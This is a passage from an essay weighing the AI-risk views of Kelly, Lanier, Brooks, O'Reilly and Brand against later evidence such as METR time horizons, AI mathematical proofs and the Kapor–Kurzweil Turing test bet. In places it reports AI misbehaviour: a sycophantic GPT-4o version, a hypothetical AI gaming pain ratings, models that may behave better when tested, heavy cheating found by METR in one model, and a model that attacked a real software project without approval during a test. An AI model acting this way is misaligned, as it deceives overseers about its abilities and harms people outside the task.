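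O'Reilly never said that such a machine was impossible. When Reese pointed out that researchers had tried for many years to simulate the nematode worm's 302 neurons and failed, O'Reilly replied that a long run of failure does not show that something can't happen. He fully expected that a machine as complex as a brain could be the equivalent of a person, and that it could then evolve faster than people do. But he ranked an AI takeover far below war and revolution as a risk.

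O'Reilly feared that AI would give us the problem Mickey Mouse has in Disney's *Fantasia*, when he orders a broomstick to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Three months after the book came out, O'Reilly wrote that we should be afraid "not that it will get a mind of its own, but that it won't."

O'Reilly offered this as an alternative to fears of rogue AI, but Bostrom's paperclip machine is also just following a foolish instruction. O'Reilly rejected the Terminator scenario while keeping the part of Bostrom's argument about goals. He differed from Bostrom mainly over how soon a machine would be powerful enough for a bad goal to be fatal.

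If O'Reilly's complaint was that we tell computers to do the wrong thing, Reese asked, "Isn't that the same?" O'Reilly said it wasn't. He thought anticipating the worst fear was an unproductive way to live, and that people should start from what they want technology to do for everyone. Governments and companies, he thought, should then set boundaries and incentives, watch for things going wrong, and correct them. His example was computer security, where building one big wall had failed and adapting to attacks had worked better.

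This answer describes a method that works well for mistakes people can survive. Software companies, for example, fix a security hole after someone finds it, sometimes after someone has exploited it. O'Reilly did not explain how the method would deal with a mistake that prevents any further correction, although six years later he used an idea that could have helped him.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

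O'Reilly (2023) responded to the pause letter in April with *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*. He compared the release of ChatGPT to the first Model T leaving Ford's factory in 1908 and asked whether pausing the assembly line then would have helped anyone foresee what mass production would do to society. He thought companies should disclose what they were doing and regulators should not overreact to "AI alarmism in the press."

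O'Reilly accepted that regulators might have to act ahead of the industry in one case, when a decision is very hard to undo. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, calls such a decision a one-way door. O'Reilly thought that small language models might be an example, because anyone can run them on a laptop and nobody can recall them. He did not apply the idea to losing control of a superintelligence, although that would be the clearest example.

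Two weeks after the extinction statement appeared, O'Reilly (2023) quoted it at the start of *The Alignment Problem Is Not New*. He warned that a superintelligent AI might not share human values, and that an obedient one might carry out a disastrous wish, like King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold. He called Bostrom's paperclip story far-fetched, but wrote that "We have already created a race of paperclip maximizers", meaning corporations.

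An obvious objection to O'Reilly's argument is that it should make people more worried about AI. Some companies sold addictive drugs by deception even though they had human managers and were subject to courts and regulators. If people can't keep companies to decent goals when those companies are made up of humans and act slowly, they have little reason to expect success with software that acts much faster.

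By 2023 O'Reilly largely accepted this. His first lesson from corporate failures was that companies own AIs, so AIs "will inherit their objectives". He saw little hope of building AI that serves human flourishing until companies serve it too. He still viewed companies as misaligned machines, but he now used the comparison to argue for immediate controls on AI, whereas in 2017 he had used it to direct attention away from superintelligence. He also criticized Sam Altman for suggesting that regulation should apply only to more powerful future models.

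There is some evidence that AI models can inherit Facebook's problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and partly blamed its use of their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training.

Better companies would not be enough, however. Suppose a charity with no shareholders builds an AI to relieve pain and trains it on patients' later pain ratings. The AI may learn to get low ratings by sedating patients or persuading them to report less pain, whether or not they are any better. It would then have the wrong goal even though everyone at the charity meant well. O'Reilly's proposals deal with companies that choose bad goals. The researchers who worry most about superintelligence are also trying to work out how to give a machine the goal its makers intended.

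O'Reilly wanted research on training models to satisfy several goals at once, none of them to the maximum. He compared money in a business to gas in a car. A driver has to watch the gauge, but the trip "is not a tour of gas stations." A machine that stops when it has made enough paperclips is safer than one that never stops, as long as its makers can define "enough" and get the machine to stop there.

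### Keeping books on AI

O'Reilly models his practical proposals for AI on accounting. Medieval merchants invented bookkeeping to manage their own ventures, and governments made it compulsory much later. In the United States, an independent board writes detailed rules for what a company must report, the Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to follow them, and auditors check the results. O'Reilly wants a similar standards board, regulator and auditors for AI.

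He would start with the measures that AI companies already use to run their own systems, including stress test results, methods for training a model to avoid harmful answers, and defenses against users who try to get around that training. He also wants descriptions of the training data and public reports of incidents. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, which he wrote with the legal scholars Gillian Hadfield and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, proposed registration as a first step. In *Preliminary Thoughts on the White House Executive Order on AI*, O'Reilly (2023) called that October's order "a great piece of work" but asked for stronger disclosure rules.

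O'Reilly used Google's annual reports to look up how much of its advertising revenue came from ads on other companies' websites. The share had fallen from nearly 30 percent in 2011 to about 18 percent in 2016, which he took as a sign that Google was keeping more of the web's business for itself. But Google's total ad revenue more than doubled in those years, so ads on other sites still brought in more money than before. Readers can debate his interpretation only because Google has to publish both figures every year in the same form.

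Nothing comparable existed for AI when O'Reilly made his proposal. If one company reported that 40 of 10,000 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of its model succeeded, and another reported "strong protections", nobody could tell which was safer. Customers and regulators could compare the two if both had to run the same test and let an auditor repeat it.

O'Reilly had been working on disclosure by technology platforms with the economist Ilan Strauss since before ChatGPT, and Rockefeller Foundation's *Tim O’Reilly on the attention economy* records that the philanthropic firm Omidyar paid for some of the research. The two went on to run the AI Disclosures Project. In 2025 the project found signs that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on O'Reilly Media's own paywalled books. The researchers had to infer this by testing whether the model recognized passages, since OpenAI does not publish a list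 of its training data. O'Reilly has an obvious commercial interest in the answer, but the episode also supports his case for disclosure. He has held to the comparison with accounting. In August 2025 O’Reilly Media ran an article from his newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, called *One Year Later: What Can AI Learn from Accounting Standards?*

Audited accounts do not prevent every disaster. O'Reilly himself cites the bank regulators who reacted too slowly to mortgage-backed securities before the financial crisis, although the banks had published accounts throughout. AI adds a difficulty that accountants don't face, because an AI that recognizes a test may behave better during it. Disclosure would still help researchers see which tests a company had run, but they could not tell from it whether to trust the results.

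### Normal, singular or in between

In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant that AI would change the world over decades, as electricity and the car did. Thompson (2026) points out in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they did not mean AI was dull or unimportant. Narayanan explained to O'Reilly that the change happens in four stages. Researchers invent a capability, companies turn it into products, early users work out what the products are good for, and whole industries and legal systems adapt. The last stage takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they realized they could give each machine its own small motor.

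O'Reilly welcomed the theory that August in *Is AI a "Normal Technology"?*, and described the belief that AGI was just around the corner as a map that might be wrong. He also reported Narayanan's view that ordinary regulation and market pressure could keep AI safe without a pause, and that even self-improving AI would not be an exception. O'Reilly wrote "I agree" a little later, after Narayanan had said that people can decide how AI spreads through society. It is less clear that he endorsed the remarks about self-improvement.

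The objection to Kelly's case for patience also applies here, because the four stages are mostly about customers. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) raises another doubt by describing AI as "far more unknowable" than electricity or the internet.

By December O'Reilly was less committed. In O'Reilly Media's *What if AI in 2026 and beyond*, he and his colleague Mike Loukides considered both the normal-technology view and an "economic singularity", in which AI soon does most mental work and earlier technologies are no guide. They wrote that a leap in ability that surprised even insiders, robots that could cope with unfamiliar places, or success in fields far from programming would point to the singularity. A continued need for human supervision, or security holes that nobody could close, would suggest that AI was a normal technology. They bet that practical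 limits such as power and money would slow adoption.

They thought the most likely outcome was "something in between". AI might achieve "something like AGI for coding, text, and video" while remaining a normal technology for physical tasks and complex reasoning. Complex reasoning was a poor example, since AI has gone on to prove theorems. O'Reilly had earlier compared superintelligence to overpopulation on Mars, but he now thought something like AGI might be close in several kinds of work, which narrowed his claim that superintelligence is far off.

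### The race he would rather not run

Most of O'Reilly's recent writing is about work and money. His articles include *The End of Programming as We Know It* (February 2025), in which he argued that AI would change programmers' jobs without abolishing them, and *The World Needs More Software Engineers* (April 2026). In *The AI economy's missing plumbing*, he complained that AI labs promise enormous growth from AGI without explaining how the money would reach people who could buy what AGI produced.

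*Human-Pilled* (O'Reilly, 2026), which he published in October, is his latest statement. He accepts computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with enough computing power beat methods built on human expertise. He finds it disturbing that the AI laboratories study how to stop AI from going rogue and how many jobs it will destroy, but not how to create new opportunities for people. Earlier technologies needed inventions that created such opportunities. YouTube, for instance, built a system that identifies copyrighted music in users' videos and lets the copyright owner collect the advertising money. O'Reilly wants a similar system for the people whose expertise AI agents use. His own company sells such expertise and would benefit.

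In a passage that the blog (Roughly) Daily reproduced, O'Reilly wrote that "we've been told" the game is a race to superintelligence that will enrich the winners "and maybe impoverish, or even kill, everyone else." He was describing other people's story and asked whether it was the game we ought to be playing, so the sentence doesn't show that he changed his mind. In these writings, he gives no date for superintelligence and no probability of extinction, and he doesn't claim that extinction could not happen. He still worries more about how companies behave and how money is distributed than about rogue AI.

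O'Reilly attributes the race to the companies' finances. They have raised so much money that they have to build hugely successful businesses to repay it, whatever their leaders would prefer. Lanier also blames the owners of the biggest computers, though he is more interested in what they owe the people whose work they use. O'Reilly's explanation again supports people who fear superintelligence. If investors' demands push every laboratory to go faster than its leaders think wise, the laboratories are less likely to stop when a system looks dangerous.

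In *Missing Mechanisms*, a response to O'Reilly's essay, his former business partner Battelle (2026) picks out "runaway magic" as one of the essay's memorable phrases and opens with a picture from *Fantasia*. But O'Reilly has become less sure that AI, like the film's broomsticks, only follows orders. In 2017 he said that AI pursuing its own goals was not the thing to fear. In 2023 he wrote that AI systems do what they are told "for now, at least". In *Human-Pilled* he wrote that only a human sets a model's knowledge in motion, then added in parentheses that this was "changing a little" as people give agents long tasks, and that "we will have to come to grips with it."

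O'Reilly wants to counter the power of the big laboratories with open models, which anyone can download and run. They would make it harder for a few companies to dictate terms to everyone else. But releasing them is also the irreversible step he warned about in 2023. If one turned out to be dangerous, no company could withdraw it, and no auditor would know who was running it. He now welcomes that open models keep getting closer to the best closed ones.

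## What has Stewart Brand said about AI?

In 1999 Brand called the prospect of superintelligence frightening and urged people to prepare for it. This puts him closer to the people his friends Kelly, Lanier, Brooks and O'Reilly were arguing with. Each of the four argued at some point that superintelligence was unreal, far off or the wrong thing to fear, but Brand has no such argument on record.

### "A frightening prospect for humanity"

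The fourth chapter of *The Clock of the Long Now*, Brand's book about long-term thinking and the 10,000-year clock, is called "The Singularity." Brand credits the idea to the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In Vinge's stories, a few people emerge after being sealed off from the world and find that everyone else has vanished. Before the record stopped, inventions that once took years had begun to take months, then days. Brand lists the causes people had suggested for such an event, including self-copying nanomachines and a machine intelligence that takes over its own improvement. He doesn't choose among them or say whether the event will happen.

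Brand writes more about how the expectation affects people. If they think the next few decades are unknowable, they stop planning for them, and recklessness starts to pass for "swift and decisive action." A quarter of a century later, O'Reilly describes something similar in his account of AI companies racing one another.

The chapter ends with Brand assuming "that we will somehow dodge it or finesse it". He gives no argument for this hope, but he adds that one way to dodge it is to warn people early and begin to build in correctives. People who fear superintelligence give the same advice, whereas Kelly now thinks it is too early for rules.

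Brand later hosted talks on the subject. According to his website, he started the Long Now Foundation's monthly talks in 2003, ran them for sixteen years and summarized them for publication, with some help from Kelly. The summaries mostly report what the speakers thought, so they are better evidence of Brand's interests than of his beliefs. Brand (2004) summarized *The Singularity*, in which the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling treated runaway technology as both a real threat and a fantasy that deserved mockery. Sterling said the idea had no business model, but he also worried about human thought becoming industrialized and discussed ways to slow it down, such as a Nobel Prize for scientific restraint.

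Three years later, Vinge (2007) told a Long Now audience that AI would probably bring about a Singularity within a few decades. He doubted that AIs would exterminate humanity, since he expected them to be wise enough to keep people as a backup. Brand asked how long AIs would be smart enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to keep them, and Vinge answered, "About four hours."

Brand's question was a good one because it separated an AI's power from its reasons to spare us. Brooks failed to make that distinction when he dismissed the paperclip machine ten years later. Vinge may have been joking, but if the period were that short, any correctives would have to be in place beforehand. Still, Brand was only asking, and may not have expected any of this to happen.

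### Fast layers and slow layers

Brand's most useful idea for thinking about AI is pace layers, a general model of how societies change that he also described in the 1999 book. The model divides a civilization into six layers that move at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers try new things, and the slow ones keep what works and restrain the rest. Trouble starts when one layer forces its pace on another. If commerce sets the pace of fishing, for example, boats can catch fish faster than the fish breed, until hardly any are left.

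If AI companies release a new model every four months and a law takes three years to write and bring into force, nine new models will come out in that time. Something like this happened with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT came out about halfway through, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models.

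Brand's model suggests that some of this delay is healthy. A legislature that waits can see which problems last and avoid writing a permanent law about a passing fashion. But the slow layers can restrain a fast one only if they survive its mistakes and it still depends on them. AI still depends on people for power and chips, but people disagree about whether its mistakes will always be survivable. A new virus, for instance, can spread around the world before most governments agree on a response.

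Kelly used the same idea more hopefully in *Technium Unbound*, a 2014 Long Now talk. He described nature as slow, humanity as faster and technology as faster still, and said that they build on rather than replace one another. That has been true so far of technologies that people operate, but it is less certain for one that could operate itself.

### Redwoods and a hummingbird

Brand has said little about AI since ChatGPT came out. In a November 2024 essay, he argued that people should work on keeping civilization going rather than fixate on how it might end. Someone who thought AI very dangerous could accept this advice about where to direct attention.

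Most of Brand's remarks about AI come from publicity for his 2026 book, *Maintenance: Of Everything, Part One*, which is about the upkeep of boats, vehicles, weapons and much else. AI came up only once in Steve Rose's Guardian interview with him that February, *Tech legend Stewart Brand on Musk, Bezos and his extraordinary life*. Brand said that psychedelics had leveled off while computers had been "an exponential takeoff", and Rose presented AI as the latest part of that takeoff. The interview does not mention AGI or extinction.

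Brand said much more on 24 April 2026, in The Ezra Klein Show's *Stewart Brand, Silicon Valley’s Favorite Prophet, on Life’s Most Important Principle*. Klein told Brand that he had first seen a physical copy of the Whole Earth Catalog at OpenAI's offices, where people were explaining that they didn't understand how their own systems worked. Nobody fully owns a large language model by the standard Brand had given earlier, that really owning something means knowing how it works and how to fix it.

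Brand described AIs as "kind of alien intelligences", much as Kelly has, but said that people can partly understand them because they learned from human communication. He expected AI to "move beyond human thought pretty quickly." This is the closest he has come to forecasting superintelligence in his recent interviews, though he may have meant only that AI would stop imitating human thinking.

He then compared people to redwood trees trying to communicate with a hummingbird. The bird may live in the tree, but it moves too fast for the tree to follow. He said AI was adding new pace layers to the world.

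The comparison is more worrying than it sounds. In Brand's model, slow layers keep fast ones in check, but a redwood has no control over a hummingbird. The tree's safety depends on what its faster neighbors want and can do. A hummingbird has no reason to harm the tree and couldn't do much damage anyway, but loggers, who also move fast compared with redwoods, have cut down about 95 percent of the old coastal forest since 1850.

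Brand touched on what AIs might want when he talked about horses, which people have maintained for 6,000 years and which can show affection in return. He thought people might ask for AIs that care back, wondered whether such AIs would mean it or only pretend, and suggested that designers might make the caring real. People who work on AI safety share that hope, but they can't yet reliably tell real concern from pretense.

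He also called himself an optimist and said this was "fatal for maintenance", because good maintainers are pessimists who are always looking for what could go wrong. He was talking about maintenance in general. If the point also applies to AI, it favors the people Kelly calls doomers.

Brand gave no date for AGI and no probability of extinction in either interview. He never made a case against superintelligence, so he had no such position to revise or keep. He is 87 and has planned twelve more parts of *Maintenance*, so the fact that he has said little about AI is not evidence either way.

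The Long Now Foundation's recent program is not evidence of Brand's views either, because he stopped choosing the speakers in 2019. The foundation published an essay by the Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2025), who argues that today's AI is really intelligent. He conceded then that no AI had extended human knowledge on its own, but AI has since done so. In October 2026 the foundation advertised *On Interdependence*, a conversation between Agüera y Arcas and the writer Baratunde Thurston, with the message that cooperation rather than dominance will shape our survival. Cooperation is common in nature, but mostly among creatures that gain something from each other. Agüera y Arcas wrote in his essay that new ways to cooperate also make new forms of manipulation and parasitism possible.

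### The bet on the Turing test

Through Long Bets, the project that Brand and Kelly founded, a skeptic agreed in advance on what would prove him wrong. When Wired launched the project in 2002, it explained that anyone who doubts a grand claim can ask, "Would you bet on that?" The foundation keeps the terms public for as long as the bet lasts, and the stakes go to charity.

The first wager, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), was for $20,000. Mitch Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus, bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil bet that one would. If Kapor wins, the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which he helped start. Otherwise, it goes to Kurzweil's own foundation.

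Kapor argued that people learn mainly from experience, through bodies, senses and emotions. They never write down much of what they learn this way, so a machine that had only read books would be recognizable as a machine. He also pointed out that AI researchers had been too optimistic for fifty years. Kurzweil answered that computing power was growing exponentially and that engineers would copy the human brain's methods with the help of scanners the size of blood cells. He said that once a machine had mastered basic language, it could quickly read everything people had written.

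Both were partly wrong about how machines would learn to talk. LLMs learned mostly from text, yet they can discuss tastes and feelings well enough to fool many people in a short conversation. Kurzweil was right that machines would learn by reading, but engineers didn't build them by scanning brains.

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules:

1. Three judges each chat by text for two hours with each of four candidates, one computer and three people. That makes 24 hours of interviews.
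2. Each judge decides whether each candidate is human. The computer has to fool at least two judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Because of the ranking, the computer can fail even if it fools enough judges. For example, two judges might call all four candidates human but both rank the computer last, which would put its median rank below everyone else's.

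Kapor, Kurzweil and a third person acceptable to both run the test as a committee, with substitutes if necessary. This is stricter than Brooks's scorecard, because Brooks grades himself. The rules require at least three trials in each session but don't specify how many the computer must pass.

The bet is still undecided, and Kurzweil has been careful about claiming victory. When people announced in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, he tried it and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected many more dubious claims before a real success.

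The evidence has become much stronger since then. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, people picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. If each of the three judges in the bet had the same independent chance of being fooled, the chance of fooling at least two would be about 82 percent. But those judges will have two hours with the machine, and the committee can pick people who know its weaknesses.

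The extra time may matter. Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, ran a longer game with GPT-4, and only one participant mistook it for a person. They suspected that short time limits explained earlier successes, though GPT-4 was also an older model. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) started from the expectation that the Finnish language and culture would make imitation harder. In 36 games, the judges were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times, about what guessing would achieve.

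Many forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. In *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, Barnett (2020) asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus about the bet, and the 525 who answered gave an 85 percent chance that a machine would pass the test.

A win for Kurzweil would now mean less than either man expected. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from a research center at Cambridge, notes that the field largely gave up the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Bergen told UC San Diego that the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine is, since AI already answers many questions faster and more accurately than people. To pass, a machine has to hide this advantage, because if it proves a difficult theorem in a minute, the judge will know it isn't a person. Kapor could therefore win the bet in 2029 even if machines were doing most intellectual work by then.

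A bet on useful abilities would avoid this problem. In 2022 the AI critic Gary Marcus proposed one to Elon Musk, who expected AGI by 2029. Marcus's list of tasks included cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing long programs without bugs. Other experts raised the stake to $500,000, and Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk had not replied when Fortune (2022) reported on the challenge that June.

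## Which of their arguments has AI progress since overtaken?

Kapor and Kurzweil agreed in advance on how to settle their bet. Kelly, Lanier, Brooks and O'Reilly set no such terms for most of their arguments, but six of their arguments still implied predictions about machines or the economy. There is now enough evidence to check all six, although far more of it concerns software and mathematics than homes or offices.

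### One model against the specialists

Kelly's comparison of AI to a Swiss Army knife led people to expect that a program built for one job would beat a model built for all of them. OpenAI ran something close to a test of this on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. It first made a specialist by giving the reasoning model o1 extra training in programming and designing a procedure by hand for choosing which of its many attempts to submit. Under contest rules, the specialist scored 213 points, around the middle of the human field. OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a newer general model, without any such procedure, and it scored 396, enough for a gold medal. Because o3 was newer, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generality, but it does show that a few months' progress in general models outweighed the specialist's extra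 training and hand-designed procedure.

General language models also overtook specialized systems in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind tested two systems built for formal proof and geometry on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. People had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took up to three days. The systems scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. A year later, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI read the new problems in English, wrote their proofs in ordinary prose within the contest's time limit, and scored 35 each, enough for gold. Google had given its model some extra training in mathematics, but it was still a version of the company's general chatbot model.

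Specialized programs kept their lead over general language models in other fields. When general language models played a chess tournament in August 2025, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen put the winner's rating at about 1,200, that of a casual club player. The best chess programs have ratings above 3,500. Specialized networks also led in forecasting hurricanes and predicting the shapes of proteins, where the data are measurements rather than text.

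Kelly's maxim holds in those fields, but it matters less than it seems to because a general agent can use specialist software. An agent that plays chess badly can install a chess program and pass on its moves, as a person would. Unlike the knife in Kelly's comparison, which has to carry all its blades, an agent can fetch the tool it needs. Progress in general models has overtaken Kelly's argument in programming and mathematics. In other fields, specialized programs may stay better for a long time without limiting what a general system can get done.

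### Hours of human work

In 2017 Kelly found no exponential growth in AI's output, for which no good measure yet existed. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, has published one since March 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can mark as done or not done.
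2. It pays skilled people to attempt most of them and records how long they take when they succeed.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the agent's chance of success on a task of any length. The length at which the chance is 50 percent is the agent's 50 percent time horizon.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person. The agent usually finishes several times faster, so a five-hour horizon doesn't mean that it works alone for five hours.

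The curve gives the chance of success as 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task, *H* is the 50 percent horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, collects METR's figures for recent models.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
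| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

For Mythos Preview, the two horizons imply a *k* of about 0.8. By the formula, it should succeed at about 91 percent of one-hour tasks, but reach 99 percent only on tasks under four minutes long. METR would need many more short tasks to check the 99 percent estimate. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes would therefore get much less use out of this model than the 17-hour figure suggests.

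In January 2026 METR (2026) calculated that the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 196.5 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. It now estimates 129 days for the period since 2023, with a range of 104 to 158. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon grows about 360-fold in three years. Across the range, growth is between about 120-fold and 1,500-fold, and even at the slower pace since 2019 it is nearly 50-fold.

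Kelly had defined exponential growth as doubling in power at regular intervals, and this is what METR found. The growth also surprised people who study it professionally. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50 percent horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts had been much too conservative.

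Kelly could reasonably answer that the doubling comes from the choice of unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculates how hard METR's tasks are for AI systems rather than how long they take people. For most task lengths, doubling the human time adds about the same amount of difficulty. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals therefore means that the level of difficulty AI can handle rises in a straight line, which is what Kelly inferred from Kurzweil's message in 2017. The paper also finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so models that went from 3 minutes to 30 improved much less than models that went from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both made a tenfold gain. Still, companies pay for work by the hour, so hours are a sensible unit for judging what AI can take over.

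The exact horizons are less reliable than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. But if the recorded human times were off by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, every horizon would be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. METR warns that its figures above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert, only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people that long.

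Cheating has made the newest models even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. The 50 percent horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates reliable.

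A more basic limitation is that the tasks are tidier than most work. METR's two-hour task requires no knowledge of a project's history and no consultation with colleagues, so METR compares it to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, looked at figures OpenAI and Google had released about their internal work. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave the best models of September 2026 an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours. On real work, the horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which is 133 and 177 times shorter. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the gaps shrank but were still 33-fold and 41-fold. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

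Four months is a short time from which to judge a trend. Researchers also give their agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hold down the success rate. But the gap is too big to dismiss on these grounds. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports other OpenAI figures that are just as uneven. Agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models.

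METR has begun to add tasks that require judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the tests useful, but that newer models such as Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from clearly below it a year before.

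Kelly's claim that AI's output shows no exponential growth is out of date for tasks that a computer can grade. Models have also improved at work that takes judgment, but nobody has shown that this improvement is exponential.

### Where thinking is enough

Kelly's attack on thinkism led people to expect that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for experiments. Mathematics and theoretical computer science require almost no experiments, so they show what AI can do when nearly all the work is thinking.

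The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, concerns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The solver has to set *n* switches so that they meet a list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> steps. Cleverer methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of *n*, but the hypothesis was that no method could get it below some fixed fraction. With 10,000 switches, a fraction of one tenth would give an exponent of 1,000. If the exponent were, hypothetically, the square root of *n*, it would be 100.

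On 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* gives another refutation. An internal Claude model had found the paper's central algorithm ten days before OpenAI's release, with no human input. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. People could have found the idea during the previous 27 years without new data or equipment, but they missed it.

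Earlier that month OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems, finding answers even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the problems exactly. In November AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers, open since 1859. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers had estimated when AI would solve a problem of this rank. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's review of recent forecasts, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

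This shows how much a better thinker can work out from what people already know, at least in fields where a proof can settle a question. It doesn't refute Kelly, whose examples were cells, fusion reactors and particle colliders.

Evidence from biology supported him better. In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense that scientists adapted for editing genes. If an agent does as much in an hour as a person, the agents did about ten years of full-time work in less than a day. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered it essentially the same finding as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. In early October nobody knew what the system does. Finding out requires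 experiments on living cells, and adding agents doesn't make cells grow faster. The search also relied on DNA that people had spent decades collecting and sequencing.

AI research falls in between, since it needs experiments but runs them on computers. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured by a combined score on many tests. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, though METR had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so outsiders can't judge for themselves.

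By the arithmetic behind Kelly's argument, faster thinking alone could produce a speedup of 1.9 only if thinking took up at least 47 percent of a project's time, compared with a fifth in the earlier drug example. If AI did cause the whole gain, either thinking takes up nearly half of AI research time or AI has also helped with the experiments, by running more of them or choosing better ones. Either would weaken Kelly's argument in the field where it matters most.

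OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), is more cautious. It says the company now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it also expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress slower than the growth in code and experiments, and says that people still decide which ideas to pursue. Kelly's criticism of thinkism still holds for biology but not for mathematics. For AI research, the evidence so far leans against him without settling the question.

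### Proofs from a mash-up

Lanier describes a language model as a program that mashes up people's work, which led many readers to expect polished versions of things people had already written. The proofs went well beyond that. Nobody had written down a method for 3-SAT of the kind OpenAI and Anthropic found, and most experts believed none existed. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson relays a comment on the Unique Games proof from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

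Lanier could reply that the proof uses definitions, lemmas and techniques that people developed, and that those people deserve credit. They do, but the same is true of every proof that Moshkovitz or any other mathematician has published. Lanier's description has failed as a guide to the limits of AI, at least in mathematics, because a mash-up can contain a construction that nobody has seen before. His argument about who should get credit and money is as strong as before, and perhaps stronger, since there is more money to divide.

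The claim that AI is only a tool raises the separate question of whether a system stays within the job people give it. In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported that a model had attacked a real software project during a test that summer. Nobody had approved the attack, and it caused no real harm.

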